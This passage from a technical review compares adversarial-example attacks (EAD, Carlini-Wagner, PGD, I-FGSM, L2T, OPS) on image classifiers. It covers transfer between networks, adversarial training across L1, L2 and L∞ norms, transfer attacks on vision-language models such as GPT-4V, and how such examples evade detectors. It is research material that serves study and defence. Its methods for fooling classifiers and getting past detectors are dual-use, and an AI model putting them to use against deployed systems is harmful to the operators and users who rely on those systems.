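| EAD, κ = 10 | 27.4% | 25.8 / 3.21 / 0.88 | 39.9% | 19.2 / 2.64 / 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% | 49.6 / 5.18 / 1.00 | 94.5% | 34.3 / 4.19 / 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% | 93.5 / 7.71 / 1.00 | 99.6% | 57.7 / 5.84 / 1.00 |
| EAD, κ = 70 | 67.2% | 148.9 / 10.36 / 1.00 | 99.8% | 90.8 / 7.72 / 1.00 |

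EAD transferred better than the Carlini–Wagner attack at every κ, and by a wide margin at κ = 10. In the targeted case, EAD at κ = 30 also transferred better than PGD and I-FGM, with at most about a third of their L1 distortion.

The near-perfect untargeted rates for PGD and I-FGM mean very little, because these attacks were allowed to change each pixel by well over 0.5. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker with a limit above 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, which defeats any classifier.

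Transfer from a single source was harder. The next table gives the rates, with average L2 distortion in brackets.

| κ | Carlini–Wagner, targeted | EAD, targeted | Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | EAD, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% (1.11) | 3.6% (2.22) | 1.8% (0.80) | 11.8% (1.86) |
| 30 | 4.8% (3.24) | 32.7% (3.74) | 8.5% (2.37) | 44.9% (3.13) |
| 50 | 51.5% (5.46) | 67.2% (5.40) | 46.9% (3.87) | 81.0% (4.32) |
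| 70 | 75.8% (7.50) | 82.7% (7.23) | 89.7% (5.38) | 94.7% (5.57) |

For PGD and I-FGM, Sharma and Chen report targeted rates of 41.2% and 39.2%, and untargeted rates above 99%.

### Does the L1 penalty itself help here?

EAD's lead over the Carlini–Wagner attack could again come from its solver rather than its L1 penalty. Sharma and Chen's runs help separate these explanations because they use the same solver with different values of β, the weight on the L1 penalty.

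With the ensemble and κ = 50, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.01 barely changed targeted transfer, which went from 98.7% to 98.5%. Since β had so little effect, the solver probably explains why the Carlini–Wagner attack reached only 92.9%. At κ = 10, however, the same increase in β raised transfer from 1.4% to 27.4%.

A larger β also increases L2 distortion at a given κ, so part of that improvement may come from larger changes. With a single source, we can roughly correct for this by comparing transfer rates at the same distortion. At β = 0.0001, targeted transfer was 36.8% with an average L2 distortion of 4.76, and 75.1% with 6.63. A straight line between these points gives about 50% at 5.40, while EAD with β = 0.01 reached 67.2% at that distortion. The comparison isn't exact because the averages cover only examples that transferred, but the penalty seems to help against this network.

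The network's first layer may explain this. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of its 32 filters matter, and that each of these three applies a threshold to single pixels. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the thresholds as about 0.3 and 0.7. A filter with the 0.3 threshold outputs a multiple of x − 0.3 if the pixel value x is above 0.3, and zero otherwise. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an attacker who can raise them by only 0.3 can't get a signal through these filters.

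Suppose an attacker changes black pixels with an L2 distortion of exactly 2. The attacker could raise 49 pixels by 0.286 each, which leaves every filter at zero, or raise four pixels to 1, which puts each of them 0.7 above the lower threshold. The L1 distortion is 14 in the first case and 4 in the second, so an L1 penalty pushes the attack towards the second kind of change.

Sharma and Chen didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results. If it's right, the penalty's benefit depends on a peculiarity of this network and may be smaller on other networks.

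### Do the examples refute the network's claim?

One objection is that Sharma and Chen attacked the network with larger distortions than it was trained to resist. Even at κ = 10, the successful EAD examples had an average L∞ distortion of at least 0.73, over twice the training limit of 0.3. The Carlini–Wagner examples that averaged less than 0.3 barely transferred. With a single source and κ = 10, only 1.8% of the untargeted ones succeeded, and the network gets 1.2% of unaltered pictures wrong anyway.

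Mądry and colleagues had stated their set S in advance and called broader notions of similarity an important direction for future research. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defence is often easy to break if the attacker ignores such limits, so they kept to the ones each defence's developers had chosen. Of nine defences from one 2018 conference, they broke six completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that survived. Athalye and colleagues cite Sharma and Chen only for the narrower point that training on L∞ examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures.

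Sharma and Chen reply that the L∞ limit is unrealistic because a real attacker doesn't have to respect it. They also argue that their examples look little changed despite the high L∞ distortion. They show EAD examples next to PGD examples with a similar L∞ distortion of about 0.8, and the PGD examples look far noisier.

That comparison is lopsided, since the PGD examples had about 14 times as much L1 distortion on average. PGD left visible noise even at the limit of 0.3, where the example Sharma and Chen show didn't transfer. The limit therefore allows some pictures that look heavily altered and rules out others that may look cleaner. Sharma and Chen judged how the pictures looked themselves, without asking other people.

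The EAD pictures in the comparison also come from κ = 10, where untargeted transfer was 39.9%. The rates near 99% required an average L2 distortion of 5.8 or more, and Madry and colleagues say that a distortion of 4 is large enough to make people misread digits too. So the evidence supports a transfer rate of about 40% for examples that look clean, which is still high for a network that was supposed to be robust.

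I think both sides are right about different things.

None of these results concern the claim about changes of up to 0.3, so that claim stands. But L∞ distortion is a poor measure of what people notice, as later tests with viewers confirmed.

Mądry and colleagues also reported, as a secondary finding, that the network kept "quite good accuracy" under L2 attacks with a distortion of up to 4.5. Sharma and Chen's results contradict this. Their untargeted Carlini–Wagner examples fooled the network 71.3% of the time with an average L2 distortion of only 3.70.

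Raising the training limit wouldn't solve the problem. Sharma and Chen retrained the network with limits from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.3, its accuracy under attack was 91.14%, but at 0.4 its accuracy was only 11.35%, with or without an attack. Ones make up 11.35% of the MNIST test set, so the network was presumably classifying every image as a 1.

### L∞ training against L1 and L2 attacks

Tramèr and Boneh measured how well training against attacks in one norm protects a network against attacks in another. They trained MNIST networks with the same architecture against different attacks and tested each network with several attacks per norm. The table gives each network's accuracy when the attacker uses whichever attack in that norm works on each picture. In the last column, the attacker can also choose the norm.

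| Trained on | L∞ up to 0.3 | L1 up to 10 | L2 up to 2 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered pictures | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞ attacks | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 attacks | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 attacks | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| the worst of all three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

On MNIST, training on L∞ attacks gave essentially no protection against L1 attacks and very little against L2 attacks. Training on either L1 or L2 attacks protected fairly well against the other, but not against L∞ attacks.

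Gradient-based attacks can easily make the L∞-trained network look more robust than it is. Its accuracy was 78.1% under L2 PGD and 78.4% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels. The network's threshold filters cause the difference. A black pixel has no effect on them until its value passes 0.3, so below that value the gradient does not show that raising it further would help. This also explains the L2 result that Mądry and colleagues measured with PGD.

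Sharma and Chen avoided the problem because their gradients came from undefended networks. Better gradient attacks can also avoid it. For example, FMN needed less L2 distortion to fool an MNIST network adversarially trained with L∞ perturbations than to fool an undefended one.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had already concluded that MNIST was "far from being solved". Some researchers described the L∞-trained network as overfitted to its norm. Tramèr and Boneh find this description somewhat unfair because the network does what its developers trained it to do. They also prove that a trade-off can be unavoidable.

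Their proof uses a simple task with two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. A small L∞ change can reverse all the weak features, while an L1 change of 2 can reverse the strong one. Reversing the weak features of a +1 example leaves a strong feature that indicates +1 and weak features that indicate −1. Reversing the strong feature of a −1 example gives the same combination. No classifier can tell the two results apart, yet their correct labels differ, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, an average of at most 50%.

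The results are less extreme on real pictures. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh limited changes to 4/255 in L∞ and 7.84 in L1. A network trained on L∞ attacks had 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 16.4% under L1 attacks, while an undefended network had zero under either. A network trained on both kinds had 65.7% under L∞ attacks, 62.5% under L1 attacks, and 61.1% when the attacker could choose between them. Gradients worked normally here. EAD, which uses them, reduced the L∞-trained network's accuracy to 17.6%, while an L1 attack without gradients left it at 52.7%.

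Tramèr and Boneh's paper lists 20 random restarts for CIFAR-10 and 40 for MNIST for the gradient attacks that support restarts. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) nevertheless says they don't mention using any, and so warns that restarts might lower their figures.

In the 2026 tests on L∞-trained networks, capping the change to each value weakened APGD-L1 but had less effect on SLIDE, so it isn't clear whether L1 attacks need large changes to single values to fool these networks.

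### Training on EAD examples

Developers can also add EAD examples to the training data. Chen and colleagues attacked each of 1,000 MNIST training pictures towards all nine wrong labels, producing 9,000 examples per method. They added these to the original training set with the correct labels, retrained the network and attacked it again. The table shows average distortions for random targets, using the L1 rule for EAD.

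| Examples added | L1 needed by EAD | L2 needed by EAD | L1 needed by Carlini–Wagner | L2 needed by Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.11 | 2.21 | 22.46 | 1.97 |
| EAD | 17.04 | 2.65 | 26.11 | 2.47 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 15.49 | 2.63 | 24.97 | 2.47 |
| both | 16.83 | 2.66 | 27.32 | 2.51 |

Both attacks still succeeded every time, as expected without a distortion limit. But they needed more distortion to fool the retrained networks, which kept a test accuracy of at least 99%. Training on EAD examples raised the L1 distortion that EAD needed by 21%, about twice the increase from training on Carlini–Wagner examples. The two kinds of training equally raised the L2 distortion that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed.

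Chen and colleagues conclude that EAD examples "complement adversarial training". The results support a modest version of this claim, since training on EAD examples protects better against L1 changes than training on Carlini–Wagner examples, and no less well against L2 changes. The case for combining the two sets is weaker. Training on both raised the L2 distortion that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed by less than 2% over either set alone, and EAD needed slightly less L1 distortion than after training on EAD examples only. The combined set was presumably also twice as large, and Chen and colleagues did not test 18,000 examples of one kind, so it is unclear whether variety or quantity made the difference.

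Unlike Mądry and colleagues, who build new examples against the current network throughout training, Chen and colleagues built theirs once, before retraining, so the network never trained on examples aimed at its new weaknesses. They also didn't add EAD examples to PGD training or test the retrained networks within a fixed distortion limit, so their experiment doesn't show whether EAD examples would improve a network like Mądry and colleagues'. Tramèr and Boneh's results suggest that any gain against L1 attacks would probably reduce L∞ robustness somewhat.

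## How well do the examples transfer between large image classifiers?

Adversarial examples that barely cross the source network's decision boundary rarely transfer between large ImageNet classifiers. Larger perturbations often transfer if any wrong label counts as success. But a second network seldom outputs the attacker's chosen label unless the attacker uses several source networks or a newer method. The Carlini–Wagner attack and EAD transferred poorly in the largest early comparison, which let the other attacks change the image far more.

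### From one network to another

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer between five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. For targeted attacks, they hand-picked a target label for each photograph that had little to do with its content.

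Their attack minimises a misclassification loss plus a distance term multiplied by a constant λ. For their main results they set λ to 0, which removes the distance penalty, because they found that Adam, starting from the original picture, still finds a nearby adversarial example. The learning rate, which is roughly how far Adam moves each value per step, then determines the distortion. In preliminary tests, a version that penalised any departure from a chosen distance transferred about equally well.

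The table gives their results, with distortion measured as the root-mean-square (RMS) change per colour value on a scale of 0 to 255. On this scale, Carlini and Wagner's average untargeted perturbation on ImageNet is only about 0.16. The ranges cover every pair of networks or, when four networks serve as sources, every choice of the network left out as the victim.

| Source | Goal | RMS change | Transfer |
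|---|---|---|---|
| one network | any wrong label | 1.2–1.6 | 0–16% |
| one network | any wrong label | about 23 | 61–95% |
| one network | chosen label | about 23 | 0–4% |
| one network | chosen label | about 31 | 0–5% |
| four networks | any wrong label | about 17 | 94–100% |
| four networks | chosen label | about 30 | 11–46% |

For untargeted attacks from one source, average transfer rose from 8% for the small perturbations to 80% for the large ones. Random noise as strong as the large perturbations fooled the networks on 14–33% of the photographs, so size alone explains only a small part of the 80%.

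The 100 steps of optimisation didn't help transfer. A single step along the gradient, with nearly the same RMS change, transferred 82% of the time on average. It fooled the source classifier less reliably than the optimisation did, failing on up to 5% of the photographs.

Targeted examples built on one network almost never produced the chosen label on another, and making the perturbation a third larger barely helped. Taking a single gradient step was even worse, since it usually failed to produce the chosen label on the source network. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because moving in one direction reaches few labels. When they moved an image around a plane containing VGG-16's gradient, no network output more than 21 of the 1,000 labels.

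### Attacking several networks at once

If an example fools several networks, it is more likely to exploit something that other networks share. To build such examples, Liu and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities and minimised

−log(α₁J₁ + … + αₖJₖ) + λ · distance,

where Jᵢ is the probability that network i gives the target class and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. They used equal weights and again set λ to 0.

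With four sources, 11–46% of the targeted examples produced the chosen label on the fifth network, compared with at most 5% from one source at about the same distortion. This is good evidence that using several sources helps. The rates were 38–46% when the fifth network was a ResNet and the sources included the other two ResNets. They were only 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet, which had no closely related network among the sources.

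Averaging the probabilities doesn't guarantee that the attack fools every source network. If two of four networks give the target a probability of 1 and the others give it 0, the average is 0.5 and the loss is only 0.69. In the experiments, each source network output the target label on 63–99% of the examples.

Liu and colleagues also sent targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they didn't know. Because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, the researchers judged the results themselves. Examples built on VGG-16 produced irrelevant labels 57% of the time and labels close to the intended target 2% of the time. For examples built on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Greater distortion may explain part of this gap, because the four-network examples had an RMS change of 31 levels and the VGG-16 examples 24.

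### The comparison of 18 networks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested the Carlini–Wagner attack and EAD directly, along with FGSM and its iterated form, I-FGSM. They used 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, giving 306 source–victim pairs. They drew 1,000 validation images and left out those the source misclassified. The networks take inputs of different sizes, so the researchers cropped examples or added a white border, because resizing would have disrupted the perturbations.

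Untargeted examples from FGSM transferred at least as well as those from I-FGSM, followed by those from EAD and then the Carlini–Wagner attack. Raising κ improved EAD's transfer, though it remained far worse than I-FGSM's, and helped the Carlini–Wagner attack only slightly. I-FGSM transferred better with fewer steps. All the attacks transferred much less well when they had to produce a chosen label.

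Transfer also depended heavily on the source network. Examples built on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred better than those built on other networks, whichever attack produced them. Transfer could also work better in one direction than the other. For example, I-FGSM examples built on VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but those built on Inception-v2 were much less effective against VGG. I-FGSM examples transferred nearly 100% of the time between networks of the same family (ResNet, DenseNet or VGG) with different depths.

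### Were the distortions matched?

Su and colleagues' transfer test compared attacks with different amounts of distortion. They ran I-FGSM with L∞ limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which allow changes of up to 26, 51 and 77 levels per colour value. The Carlini–Wagner attack and EAD try to keep the perturbation as small as possible. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet tests with κ = 0, EAD's average L2 distortion under the L1 rule corresponds to an RMS change of about 0.8 levels. That is smaller than the smallest perturbations in Liu and colleagues' test, which transferred only 8% of the time.

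A higher κ makes the perturbations larger, but Su and colleagues don't report by how much. Their ranking therefore shows which attack transferred best with the settings they chose, but is only weak evidence of which would transfer best at equal distortion.

The counting method also lowers the measured transfer rate at high κ, because it includes examples that failed on the source network, and the penalty attacks often fail to reach a large margin. On one small network, MobileNet-0.50-160, the attacks' success rate at κ = 40 was close to zero, although other measures showed that the network was among the easiest to fool. Su and colleagues attribute this to the networks' different ranges of logits.

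Ravikumar and colleagues report distortions for PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which allows a fairer comparison. On their SGD-trained ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10, PGD transferred slightly more often than the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 30, but its average L2 distortion was larger (1.41 compared with 0.99). The table gives transfer rates for other networks trained with SGD, with average L2 distortion in brackets.

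| Dataset and network | PGD | Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 58.6% (1.57) | 95.1% (1.19) | 15.8% (0.69) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 88.5% (1.39) | 82.8% (0.96) | 4.3% (0.21) |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 66.4% (1.52) | 65.2% (0.87) | 8.7% (0.36) |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 with batch normalisation | 71.5% (1.45) | 46.9% (0.82) | 3.8% (0.28) |

At κ = 0, PGD examples transferred more readily than Carlini–Wagner examples, which is what Ravikumar and colleagues conclude in general. At κ = 30, however, the Carlini–Wagner attack transferred much better than PGD on the CIFAR-10 VGG11 networks, with 24% less L2 distortion, and nearly as well on the CIFAR-100 VGG11 networks, with 42% less. A high-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack may therefore transfer as well as PGD or better at equal L2 distortion.

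The ranking could easily be different at equal L∞ distortion. PGD kept every change within 8/255, while the largest change in the Carlini–Wagner examples averaged 2.6 to 4.2 times that. The tests also used networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. Ravikumar and colleagues found that examples transferred considerably less between different designs, so these results don't show how the attacks would compare across ImageNet networks.

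### Distance past the boundary

The effect of κ on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggested that an example transfers better if it goes well past the source model's decision boundary. In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet test, examples with larger perturbations transferred far better, which supports this.

Moving an image further doesn't always make it more likely to fool another network, though. Liu and colleagues moved one photograph along VGG-16's gradient and found that ResNet-152 misclassified it in four separate ranges of distance, with correct predictions in between. They also found a small hole in the region where VGG-16 classifies another photograph correctly. An attack that looks for the nearest mistake could end up in such a hole, and its example wouldn't transfer because the other networks classify images there correctly.

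### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over. Let ĝ be the gradient of the source's loss and g the gradient of the victim's. An L2 attack of length ε moves the picture along ĝ. If the victim's loss is roughly linear, the move raises that loss by

ε · (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖₂ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ,

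where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack on the victim would raise it by ε · ‖g‖₂, so the cosine gives the share of the effect that transfers. The size of g matters too, because a victim with larger gradients is easier to fool from any source.

The two-pixel classifiers from earlier show this exactly. The source has weights of 3 and 4 and the victim has 4 and 3, so the cosine between them is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The change of length 0.4 lowered the victim's score by 1.92, which is 96% of the 2 needed. For the victim that uses only the first pixel, the cosine is 0.6, so the change has to be 1/0.6 times as long, or about 67% longer.

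The L1 change from the same example alters only the second pixel, and 75% of its effect transfers to the victim with weights of 4 and 3.

To test the formula, Demontis and colleagues trained linear models, support vector machines, small neural networks and other classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the sources and victims on separate sets of 5,900 digits. When the source's and victim's gradients were better aligned, the perturbations tended to be more similar, and the transfer attack tended to come closer to doing as much damage as a direct one. Both correlations were statistically significant. A second test, on software that detects malicious Android apps, gave similar results.

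It is less clear why examples transfer between large networks. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost orthogonal, with cosines close to 0, yet most of their large untargeted perturbations transferred. The formula may partly explain this. With a cosine of 0.02, a perturbation would have to be 50 times as long as in a direct attack. The large perturbations had an RMS change about 145 times Carlini and Wagner's average on ImageNet, so even very weak alignment could be enough. The small ones had only about eight times that average and would need a cosine of at least 0.125. This calculation is rough, since the networks differ and the loss is unlikely to stay linear over such long distances.

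### Simpler source models

Demontis and colleagues also found that examples transfer better from simpler source models. They trained two versions of each type of classifier, regularising one more strongly by penalising large weights more or restricting the model in some other way. For every type they compared, the more regularised version was the better source on average, even when they trained the sources on only 20% of the data.

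Their explanation is that a complex model's loss has many bumps that depend on the particular training examples. An attack can stop at a bump that a model trained on other data won't have. They retrained each source model on ten different training sets and measured how much its loss varied. Attacks from models whose loss varied more transferred less well.

The smallest perturbation that fooled a simpler, strongly regularised model was also larger than the one that fooled its less regularised counterpart. Minimum-norm attacks such as Carlini–Wagner and EAD would therefore produce larger perturbations on the simpler model, which could itself improve transfer. Demontis and colleagues avoided this complication by giving every attack the same distortion limit.

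VGG's success as a source doesn't clearly support the finding by Demontis and colleagues. Su and colleagues suggest that VGG's simple convolutional design could explain its success, but VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, five times as many as ResNet-50. Demontis and colleagues also warn that their measures of complexity can only compare models trained with the same learning algorithm.

In these tests, a victim model could also respond very differently to L1 and L2 changes. L2 attacks easily fooled random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees, on the digits. One tree labelled a digit "8" if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Because L2 attacks change almost every pixel a little, they are likely to cross such thresholds in many trees. On the Android data, an L1 limit let attacks add at most 30 of 5,000 features, and the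 forests were much harder to fool. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the sparse changes, which reach only a few trees, although the two datasets differ in other ways.

### Shared non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks share mistakes because they learn the same fragile patterns. For a task with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but does not stay useful under these changes.

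For example, suppose a faint texture adds 0.01 to certain pixels in pictures of cats and subtracts 0.01 from them in pictures of dogs. A classifier can use this texture to tell the animals apart, even though people can't see it. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.02 can replace the cat texture with the dog texture. If two classifiers rely on the texture, the same change fools both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

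1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a target class at random, such as "cat".
2. Make a small change so that an ordinary classifier labels the picture "cat".
3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat", and repeat for the whole training set.
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

Nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, yet the new classifier was fairly accurate on the ordinary test pictures. The random labels had no connection with the visible content of the pictures, so the classifier must have learned from the perturbations. The perturbations therefore contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the target class, and another classifier could learn those patterns from ordinary training.

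Liu and colleagues' results fit this account. When two of their networks both misclassified an example built on VGG-16, they gave it the same wrong label, out of 999 possible, in 13–40% of cases. This much agreement would be very unlikely if the errors were unrelated.

Shared features can't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features, and a new classifier trained on them learns nothing useful. We also can't predict from shared features alone whether examples built with an L1 or an L2 penalty should transfer better, because that would depend on whether the features are concentrated in a few pixels or spread over many.

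### Overfitting to the source

An attack can overfit its perturbation to the source model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, which compares FGSM with I-FGSM under the same L∞ limit of 16/255. On the source, a ResNet-50, I-FGSM succeeded 99.6% of the time and FGSM 49.2%. On VGG-16, I-FGSM succeeded 36.5% of the time and FGSM 54.6%. Su and colleagues' finding that I-FGSM transfers better with fewer steps is also consistent with overfitting.

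Some of the gap may come from a difference in L2 distortion. Both attacks have the same L∞ limit, but I-FGSM may change the image less overall. FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full 16 levels, whereas a value that I-FGSM raises in five steps and lowers in five ends up where it started.

Overfitting could affect the Carlini–Wagner attack and EAD even more, because over thousands of steps they remove any change that isn't needed to fool the source network. Some of those changes may be needed to fool another network, which would help explain why the attacks transfer poorly at low κ. None of these studies checked this by varying the number of steps at a fixed L2 distortion.

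### How current attacks avoid overfitting

Most current transfer attacks start from I-FGSM and try to make its steps depend less on the details of one source. Wang and colleagues review more than a hundred of them. The most common change is momentum, as in MI-FGSM, which adds each new gradient to a running total:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J/‖∇J‖₁.

MI-FGSM then moves each value in the direction of the sign of its total. Suppose μ is 1 and a value's rescaled gradients in three steps are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2. I-FGSM would raise the value twice and then lower it, while MI-FGSM would raise it all three times because the totals are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. Short-lived changes in the source's gradient therefore have less effect on MI-FGSM.

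Other attacks transform the picture before computing the gradient. DIM resizes it at random and adds padding, so that the perturbation's effect doesn't depend on lining up with the source's filters at one exact position. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced L2T, which learns which transformations to use. At each step, L2T samples several combinations of operations such as cropping, rotating and shuffling, averages the gradients for the transformed pictures, and makes the operations that raised the source's loss more likely in the next step. Trying every sequence would be impractical, because even a ten-step attack that uses one of five operations at each step has nearly ten million possible sequences.

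MEF searches for a flat region, where the source's loss stays high even if the image changes slightly. An example there is more likely to fool the victim too if the two models' decision boundaries differ only slightly. A high κ serves a similar purpose, but it requires a lead only at the example itself, not at nearby points.

### Results on convolutional networks and transformers

Wang and colleagues ran the attacks on 1,000 images with an L∞ limit of 16/255. Most untargeted attacks used ten steps. The tests included convolutional networks, several defences, and four vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate them to one another. The table gives untargeted success rates for examples built on a ResNet-50, except in the last row. The OPS attack combines many transformations with random perturbations.

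| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 40.0% |
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| DIM | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% | 41.4% |
| L2T | 95.1% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 86.4% | 48.6% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% |
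| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |
| Four sources, averaged | source | source | 32.2% | 65.3% | 43.4% |

The gains since 2018 are large, and OPS fools ViT more than seven times as often as FGSM does. Greater distortion can't explain these gains. FGSM already changes nearly every pixel value by the maximum allowed, so no other attack in the table can have much more L2 distortion.

Using four convolutional networks as sources roughly doubled the success of MI-FGSM on the transformers. But OPS did considerably better with one source, so transforming the picture can help more than adding networks. Some of this advantage may come from extra computation, since many newer attacks average gradients over many copies of the picture at each step. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation their attacks use.

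The success rates for the adversarially trained network seem too high because they count every wrong label, including any that the network would have given the unaltered picture. Even I-FGSM has a rate of 39.7%, but most of that is probably ordinary error. If so, only OPS and a few other attacks did much damage to this network.

Targeted transfer from one source has also improved greatly since Liu and colleagues' test. With 300 steps, L2T produced the chosen label on 80.5% of images for VGG-16, 84.3% for Swin and 41.5% for ViT. Wang and colleagues name Everywhere Attack as the best of the targeted attacks that transform the input, but in their table it averages 41.3% over all the networks, compared with 56.6% for L2T. L2T almost never worked on the adversarially trained network (0.2%), whereas OPS reached 45.2%.

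Simply averaging four source models, which had worked for Liu and colleagues, produced the chosen label on at most 0.9% of images for any of the transformers. Liu and colleagues attacked only convolutional networks, and their targeted examples differed from the original images by an RMS of about 30 levels, nearly twice what a limit of 16 allows.

### How penalty attacks fit into these benchmarks

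Wang and colleagues' tables include neither the Carlini–Wagner attack nor EAD, so they don't show how either compares with current attacks at equal distortion. An L∞ limit also suits neither attack. EAD's largest changes on ImageNet are usually far above the 16-level limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack stays within it, but its RMS change in Chen and colleagues' tests was only about 0.35 levels, compared with up to 16 for an attack that uses the whole limit.

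A fair test would raise κ until the penalty attacks had the same average L2 or L1 distortion as attacks such as MI-FGSM or L2T, and would separately count attacks that fail on the source model. It would also save each example as an ordinary image file before showing it to the victim model, as Wang and colleagues recommend. This step could matter more for small perturbations, which rounding can undo. Ravikumar and colleagues found that reducing the precision of the input considerably lowers transfer.

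Some current targeted methods still use parts of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Logit Attack raises the target's logit directly for 300 steps and doesn't stop at a set margin. It reached 22.8% targeted transfer to VGG-16 but only 2.4% to ViT. IDAA, which uses the tanh substitution, reached 19.4% to VGG-16 and 2.1% to ViT. Both transfer much less well than L2T, so a logit loss or a tanh substitution doesn't give good transfer without stronger protection against overfitting.

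### Vision-language models

Transfer attacks now also target vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Zhu and colleagues tested L2T on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, and on Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. They report that it beat earlier transfer attacks on both. L2T limits the change to each pixel (an L∞ limit) and has no L1 or L2 penalty. The four attacks in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* also all used an L∞ limit, set at 16 levels.

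Attacks on these models often target the connection between the picture and the text instead of a class label. VLATTACK, for instance, alternates between changing the picture and the words, which disrupts how the model matches them. The Carlini–Wagner loss would need adapting for models that answer in free text, because it compares the logits of a fixed list of classes and these models have no such list.

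## Do the examples evade detectors?

The examples often evade detectors, even when the attacker doesn't know a detector is there. EAD examples get past several detectors that catch most Carlini–Wagner examples, and Carlini–Wagner examples also get past some of these detectors when they are built with high enough confidence. Attackers who know about the detector and build examples to evade it have beaten nearly every detector that researchers have tested carefully. The best argument for detectors is that some of them force the attacker to make larger changes.

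### Detection rates, false positives and what the attacker knows

A detector gives each input a score and rejects the input if the score is past a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it rejects. A stricter threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. If a service receives a million pictures a day and 100 of them are adversarial, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% rejects 90 of the adversarial pictures, but also about 50,000 ordinary ones.

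Some papers report only the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random adversarial example a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary picture. Guessing gives 50%. A detector can have a high AUC and still catch few attacks at a tolerable false-positive rate.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge:

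- With zero knowledge, the attacker targets the classifier and doesn't know that a detector exists. This is an unaware attack.
- With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or the exact training data.
- With perfect knowledge, the attacker also has the detector's parameters.

Adaptive attacks use knowledge of the detector. A detector that fails against attacks made without this knowledge will also fail against adaptive ones, but catching unaware attacks is very weak evidence that it will catch adaptive ones. A 90% success rate in one test is therefore not equivalent to 90% in the other.

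The four studies of EAD below all use unaware attacks, and Pin-Yu Chen, one of EAD's authors, co-wrote them all. Papernot and colleagues list passing strong detectors among EAD's strengths, but they cite the same group's work for this claim.

### Feature squeezing

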